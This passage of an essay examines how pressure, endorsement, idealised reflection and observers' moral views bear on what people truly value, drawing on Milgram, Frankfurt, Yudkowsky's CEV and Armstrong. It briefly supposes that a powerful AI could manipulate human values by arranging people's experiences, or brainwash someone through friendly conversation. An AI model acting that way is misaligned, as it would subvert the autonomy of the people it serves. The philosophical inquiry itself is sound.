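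The solution was to vary the payoffs. Each participant chose between two options, each of which gave the participant and another person between one and five units apiece, making 625 possible games. In one game, I get two units either way, but I choose whether you get two or five. Someone who cares about your payoff will choose five, while someone who mainly dislikes inequality will choose two. After each choice, the model gives more weight to the motives that made that choice likely and less to the others. Over many games, this can distinguish motives that no single game could.

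By this method, most people cared about a stranger's payoff but weighted their own about nine times as heavily. They disliked being ahead more than being behind. Participants who predicted other people's choices expected them to dislike being behind more, so they were partly wrong about what motivates people even in a simple game.

The model excludes reputation and social norms by design, so we can't use it to interpret Erna's gifts. Those motives may still have affected the choices. Participants met the same identifiable partner over several rounds, and some pairs took turns choosing. If people were generous because they hoped to be repaid or to look good, some of that generosity would probably appear in the model as concern for the other person. To separate these motives from such concern, researchers would have to vary the audience as systematically as they varied the payoffs.

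### When judgements change without pressure

All these methods must also handle people who change their answers when nothing around them seems to have changed. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2026), measured how often this happens. They asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. Each patient had eight characteristics, including the years of life they stood to gain, their number of dependent children and their past drinking.

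The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session contained 60 comparisons, six of which appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the characteristics and the position of the patients so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when nearly everything favoured one patient, and changed their answers more often when they had to weigh several advantages against one another.

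These figures may understate how unstable people's preferences are. More than 1,400 people started the study, and those who passed the attention checks and kept coming back were probably more careful than the rest.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple decision rule to each person's answers in each session and checked whether that person's rules agreed across sessions. They split people at the median on both measures.

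| Repeated answers | Decision rule | People |
|---|---|---|
| More stable | More stable | 147 |
| More stable | Less stable | 49 |
| Less stable | More stable | 55 |
| Less stable | Less stable | 153 |

The median split necessarily classed about half of the participants as less stable on each measure, however steady they were. More interestingly, the groups changed in different ways. People with stable answers tended to simplify by relying more and more on whichever characteristic mattered most to them. People who were less stable on both measures kept using many characteristics but changed how much weight they gave to each.

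This instability made people harder to predict. A small neural network trained on each person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were less stable on both measures than for people who were more stable on both. For the less stable people, the errors also increased over time in three of the four tests, which suggests that their judgements drifted.

Keswani and colleagues couldn't determine whether a program should follow these changes. Someone who simplifies may have thought hard about kidney allocation and concluded that years of life matter most, in which case the program should adopt the later judgement. Or they may be tired and have stopped reading the other details, in which case it should adopt the earlier one. The choices look the same either way, so the researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons. This is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann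 identified, found here in real data.

The study also provides a baseline for experiments on pressure, because some people will answer differently in public and in private by chance. If a random tenth of the answers in Erna's office were flipped, the share giving £20 would fall from 80 to 74 per cent among the watched staff and rise from 30 to 34 per cent among the others. The measured effect of being watched would shrink from 50 points to 40. But random change of this size can't explain the 60-point difference in Milgram's laboratory.

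### What varying the pressure can establish

Observing people under several levels of pressure can show how much their behaviour changes and whether some people change more than others. It can also identify comparisons that no level of pressure reverses, such as Erna's choice of £5 over nothing. With two levels of pressure and enough choices at each, a researcher can estimate a person's objection *v* and sensitivity to pressure *p*, the two numbers in the pressure model described earlier. A third level can test the model's prediction.

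The researcher still can't tell from this what the numbers mean. A high *p* could measure how much Erna values her colleagues' goodwill or how easily they fluster her, and a high *v* could measure a real wish to keep her money or a habit of forgetting about collections when nobody is there. The formula predicts the same choices under each interpretation, so more choices of the same kind can't show which is right.

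Observing new kinds of choice can help, but only if we assume something about when people choose well. For example, to treat Erna's £5 payment to avoid the envelope as evidence that she dislikes the pressure, we have to assume that the payment wasn't itself a lapse. This is very reasonable, since she had plenty of time to think and nobody was watching, but the assumption has to come from something other than the choices it helps us interpret.

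Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies equally to people whose behaviour never changes, so the need for such assumptions isn't evidence that unstable behaviour has no values behind it. If Erna takes an apple from a full basket every quiet evening for a month, her behaviour fits two explanations equally well: she loves apples, or she hates them and always chooses wrongly. We reject the second explanation because of what we already believe about people, and we would do so however stable her situation was.

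## Which circumstances reveal what a person values?

If someone acts one way alone, another way in company and a third way under orders, the record of their behaviour won't show which way reflects their values. There are at least four answers to the question of which choices should count, and examples of two invented people can show where the answers differ.

Paul takes part in Milgram's experiment, believes the shocks are real, and obeys all the way to 450 volts. He regrets it that night and still does years later. Ruth says that voting is a duty, but she usually skips primaries. Then she receives a letter like the one in Michigan that listed the neighbours' voting records, and she votes only because the neighbours will know.

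### Choices free of pressure

The simplest answer is to count only what people do when nobody is pressuring them, which is how Kuran defines a private preference. This gives a sensible result for Paul. Hardly anyone went to 450 volts when Milgram let participants choose the level themselves, so Paul presumably values not hurting people, and the experimenter's pressure kept him from acting on that value.

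For Ruth, the same rule implies that she values an evening at home more than voting, and that the letter made her act against her values. This is odd, because the letter moved her towards what she calls a duty. Taking away other people's expectations leaves laziness, habit and bad weather in place, so the rule favours whatever is easiest, which needn't always be what a person values.

It may also be impossible to find a choice free of social influence. Ruth's belief in voting probably came from her parents and teachers, and it stays with her when she is alone. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) explains, everything people do is a response to circumstances they don't control. Some philosophers add that people need self-respect and trust in their own judgement to have their own point of view, and that others can stop them from developing either. If so, Ruth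 might not have had any values without other people, even if her upbringing distorted the ones she has.

A defender could exclude only the influences that take over a person's judgement. Philosophers agree that brainwashing and addiction do this, but not on what separates them from ordinary influences. An experimenter who keeps saying "please continue" falls in between, so we would need a further test to decide whether he took over Paul's judgement or merely influenced it.

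### Choices the person endorses

One such test is whether the person approves of the desire that moved them. Harry Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, based a theory on people's desires about their own desires. A smoker can want a cigarette and also want to be rid of the craving. Frankfurt was most interested in **second-order volitions**, which are desires to be moved to act by a particular desire. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* contrasts people who have such volitions with "wantons", who act on their desires without caring which one moves them. An unwilling addict, by contrast, wants to act on his desire to abstain but takes the drug anyway.

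Paul is like the unwilling addict, because he wishes that his pity for the learner had won. Ruth is harder to place, because the test concerns her motive as well as her act. She approves of having voted, but not of her reason, which was fear of embarrassment rather than the sense of duty she would like to act on. Frankfurt, quoted in course notes from Pomona College, describes people who sense that they lack free will because their will matches their second-order volitions only by "a happy chance". Ruth might feel the same about the 30-cent letter that got her to vote.

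Critics ask why a second-order desire should represent the person any more than a first-order one does. If it needs endorsement from a third-order desire, that desire will need endorsement too, and so on without end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt first answered that a person can end the series with a "decisive commitment", and later that being satisfied with one's motives is enough, meaning that the person feels no restlessness or resistance about them. Other philosophers have replaced second-order desires with judgements about what is worth doing, with long-term plans, or with what a person cares about.

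Even with these changes, we don't know when to ask Paul. Suppose that just after the last switch, the experimenter thanks him and explains how much people like him contribute to science. Paul may feel satisfied, like the real participant who was happy to have been of service. His restlessness might begin only at home, when his wife asks what he did that day. He gives each verdict in a particular situation, with someone listening. There may be good reasons to trust the second verdict more, but Paul's endorsement can't be one of them, because he endorses each verdict when he gives it.

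In many endorsement theories, it also doesn't matter where the endorsement came from. A man whose upbringing left him unable to question authority could give the shocks wholeheartedly, and he would still count as governing himself. To exclude this case, some philosophers require that people be able to evaluate their motives in light of everything else they believe and want, and to change them. That seems right, but it makes the quality of a person's reasoning part of the test, which is already similar to the next answer.

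### Choices with full information and clear thought

In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed testing a desire by confronting it, repeatedly and vividly, with the relevant facts and clear logic. He counted the desires that would survive as rational. In 1986 Peter Railton suggested that what is good for someone is what a fully informed, clear-thinking version of them would want their actual self to want. This definition depends on what the ideal version would want for the actual person, not on what it would do in their place. An ideal Paul might be able to resist any experimenter, so what he would do in the laboratory is a poor guide for the real Paul, but he could still advise the real Paul not to sign up.

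In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky applies this kind of idea to humanity as a whole, to say what a future superintelligence should aim for. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there. It is in box B. Giving Fred box A would respect his decision without helping him, and Yudkowsky says Fred's *volition* is for box B.

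The **coherent extrapolated volition** of humankind is, roughly, what people would want in common if they knew more, thought faster, had matured further together and were more like the people they wish they were. The last condition matters in Yudkowsky's example of Fred, who decides to kill Steve. Fred's stated reason is that Steve hurts people, but his real reason is that he hates Steve, and he hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. Without his hatred, Fred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

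Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how far to trust such a conclusion:

- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the conclusion to the person as they are now.
- *Spread* is how unpredictable the conclusion is.
- *Muddle* is how far the person's wishes contradict themselves.

He thinks that people helping a friend should go no further than the friend would readily agree to. A superintelligence could go further, but when acting on behalf of people's distant future selves, it should be much more willing to prevent things than to bring them about. If those future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons that nobody alive can understand, that may be a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but it isn't a good reason to fill everyone's life with them.

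Giving Paul full information creates a problem, because he would then know that the learner was an actor and might cheerfully press every switch. A defender of full information can reply that we want to know what he would do in the situation he believed he was in. This is reasonable, but it means someone has to choose which facts to give him: he would be told that he is free to leave and that he will regret obeying, but not that the learner is an actor.

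For Ruth, the improvements lead to different results. If she knew more, she would realise that her vote had almost no chance of deciding anything, and she might stay at home with a clear conscience. If she were more like the person she wishes she were, she would vote. She might lose that wish if she heard about the odds first, in which case the order of the improvements would matter too.

Yudkowsky recognised this kind of problem. He expects that if Fred were a hunter-gatherer who spent years learning to build an AI, different possible versions of him would probably build different ones. When a person's wishes are hard to predict and contradict one another (high "spread" and "muddle"), Yudkowsky wants the machine to wait or shut down rather than guess. This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't settle what Ruth values. He also wants the machine to consider only the desires that people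 would want it to consider. But someone has to ask Ruth which desires those are, and she may answer differently on the day of the primary and the day after.

### No special circumstance

Perhaps we don't need to choose between circumstances, and Paul's values are the complete list of what he does in each one. He spares the learner when left alone, shocks him when a scientist insists and feels ashamed at home. This view is close to Mischel and Shoda's account of personality. It includes all of Paul's choices and doesn't require a hidden self behind them. It also fits Ruth fairly well. She votes when other people will know, as many people tidy the house when guests are coming, and there may be no deeper value behind her voting.

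The drawback is that we can no longer criticise what people do under orders. Paul's list includes giving a 450-volt shock when a scientist insists, so he acted exactly in accordance with his values. His regret is on the list too, but it doesn't override the other entries. Anyone able to arrange Paul's circumstances could then get almost any behaviour from him and claim to be respecting his values.

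A defender might point out that the list includes choices between circumstances. For example, Paul would refuse if Milgram's staff invited him back. His refusal would be good evidence of what he values, but using it to overrule what he did in the laboratory gives one circumstance special authority, which this view was supposed to avoid.

A list of past behaviour also can't settle what a person values in new circumstances. *New circumstances, new values?* gives the example of a pleasant ten-minute conversation with someone who disagrees with us. Almost everyone thinks this is harmless, and most people think it is wrong to brainwash someone into obedience. These judgements don't conflict at present, because hardly anyone could brainwash a stranger in ten minutes of friendly talk, but they would if an AI could do it. One commenter replies that people's values wouldn't have changed, because people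 always wanted to keep control of themselves and had only expected conversations to have different effects. This is probably right, but it treats the wish to keep control of oneself as more basic than approval of friendly conversations, and the list alone doesn't justify that ranking.

### How observers decide

People quickly decide which circumstances reveal what someone values, and experiments suggest that they rely on their own moral views to do so. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) described characters who had changed for better or worse and asked participants whether each change came from the character's "true self", the deepest part of the person, or from a "surface self" learned from society. Participants were more likely to attribute changes for the better to the true self.

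Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of the three studies with 803 Americans. On average, participants attributed 2.7 out of four good changes to the true self, compared with 2.1 out of four bad ones. For example, 79 per cent saw a police officer's true self in a change for the better, and 50 per cent saw it in a change for the worse. This is only a tendency, since participants also attributed more than half of the bad changes to the true self. One result went the other way, with 59 per cent seeing a boss's true self in a change for the worse and 44 per cent in a change for the better.

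Participants also rated changes that liberals or conservatives tend to welcome, such as a greedy person becoming generous or an atheist becoming religious. The table shows how strongly they agreed, on a nine-point scale, that the person's true self had emerged.

| Participants | Changes in a liberal direction | Changes in a conservative direction |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| Conservatives | 5.6 | 6.6 |

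Observers also don't reliably side with a person's reflective judgement, although Frankfurt's theory would suggest that they do. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, gave each of 54 students one of two stories about a man called Jim. In one, Jim believes in racial equality but sometimes feels and acts on a pull towards discrimination. In the other, the belief and the pull are reversed. In both, he wishes the pull would go away, so by Frankfurt's test he does not value it.

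The students leaned towards agreeing that the second Jim valued equality and towards disagreeing that the first Jim valued discrimination. Their average answers were 4.4 and 6.6 on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 9 (strongly disagree). They rated his beliefs and feelings about the same in both stories, so the difference probably doesn't come from misunderstanding what he thought or felt. The students could be wrong about what valuing is, so the result doesn't refute Frankfurt. But it makes gut feelings, including ours about Paul and Ruth, a poor way to choose between theories of value. Most readers think shocking a stranger is bad, so they will probably like any theory on which the real Paul didn't want to do it.

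Moral views may influence when people blame the situation. Cullen (2018), in *When do circumstances excuse?*, asked people to explain why a Christian man who believed that gay sex was wrong had slept with a male friend after a quarrel with his father and a shared bottle of wine. Among the 364 people in the analysis, those with more negative attitudes to gay men were more inclined to cite circumstances such as the quarrel or the man's new friends (a correlation of 0.45), while those with more positive attitudes were more inclined to say that he did it because he was gay. In a second study, changing people's beliefs about how much the behaviour depended on circumstances had no clear effect on the explanations they preferred.

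Milgram's comparisons show that orders increased obedience, whether or not we approve of it. But if we go further and attribute Paul's obedience to the laboratory rather than to Paul, we could easily be doing so because we disapprove of what he did. Observers' opinions could also affect how they explain Ruth's vote. Someone who cares about turnout might say that the letter brought out her public spirit, while someone who thinks primaries are pointless might say that the neighbours bullied her.

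### Drunk and sober

There may be no fact about what a person values for these observers to get wrong. Stuart Armstrong, who with Mindermann proved the theorem about behaviour and preferences, argues in *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* that most people's values are underdetermined on questions they have hardly thought about. A new question could fall under several of a person's few moral principles, and mood or group loyalty may decide which one they apply. Armstrong suspects that chance also strongly influences the views of professional philosophers, although these are more consistent.

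This creates a dilemma for anyone who builds an AI to serve human values. If later experiences determine what people value, a powerful AI can manipulate their values by arranging those experiences. If nothing determines what people value, the AI has no definite target. Designers therefore have to choose how to fill the gaps in people's values, and Armstrong concludes that making human values fully rigorous "is not value-free".

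His example is whether people's behaviour when drunk reveals their true values. He answers by asking, "do you want it to?" Someone who decides to give weight to their drunken wishes will probably make that decision while sober. In reply, a commenter mentions a legend that the ancient Sumerians acted only on major decisions they had reached both drunk and sober. (Herodotus tells much the same story about the Persians.) Like Bernheim and Rangel's method, this rule keeps only the choices that no circumstance reverses. It is less neutral than it looks, because it lets people's drunken judgment block their sober decisions, and a sober person might reasonably object to that.

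Armstrong's argument seems right about Ruth. Her belief in voting is real but weak, and whether it outweighs a free evening depends on which circumstances we decide to trust. The argument is less convincing about Paul. His choice when left alone, his lasting regret and the advice of a better-informed self all count against giving the shocks, so we don't need to decide which of the three has authority. But I chose to make Paul regretful, and the values of a participant who stayed proud of having served science would be about as hard to determine as Ruth's.

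### Does reflection make values converge?

Yudkowsky's proposal works best if people's values grow closer as they learn and reflect. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, argue against assuming that this will happen. They use the name "Axiom of Rational Convergence" for the assumption that rational people would end up agreeing if they had enough time, information and reasoning ability, and were free from bias and coercion. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but equally consistent geometry. They think researchers can likewise drop convergence and still have a workable theory of AI safety.

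Their main evidence is that many disagreements, such as whether a fair division gives everyone the same or depends on need, effort or rank, persist even when people have more education, information and time to think. They think courts, legislatures and habits of compromise can hold a society together anyway, so they would ask "How can we live together?" instead of how to align AI with human values. They also worry that anyone who tried to put a single ideal set of values into practice would end up coercing the people who didn't share it.

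Persistent disagreement is good evidence that people won't agree soon, but it can't show whether they would agree under ideal conditions, because nobody has ever lived under them. Yudkowsky allows for disagreement. He wants the machine to act only where people's extrapolated wishes strongly cohere, and to leave options open where they don't. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge this caution, but object that he still treats the wishes of idealised people as more authoritative than those of actual ones.

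People with settled values can also disagree with each other. Ruth and a neighbour who thinks voting is a waste of time could both reflect for a century and still disagree, each with a clear and stable view. Such disagreement would be a serious problem for a plan to serve humanity's common volition, but not for Brandt's or Railton's attempts to say what is good for one person.

Leibo and colleagues make another argument that does apply to one person. They point out that communities differ over what makes an argument convincing, with some relying on experiments and others on logic, sacred texts or the wisdom of elders. If no standard of reasoning is neutral, "thinking clearly" could mean several things even for Ruth alone. One ideal Ruth might calculate the odds that her vote will matter and stay at home, while another might listen to her grandmother and vote.
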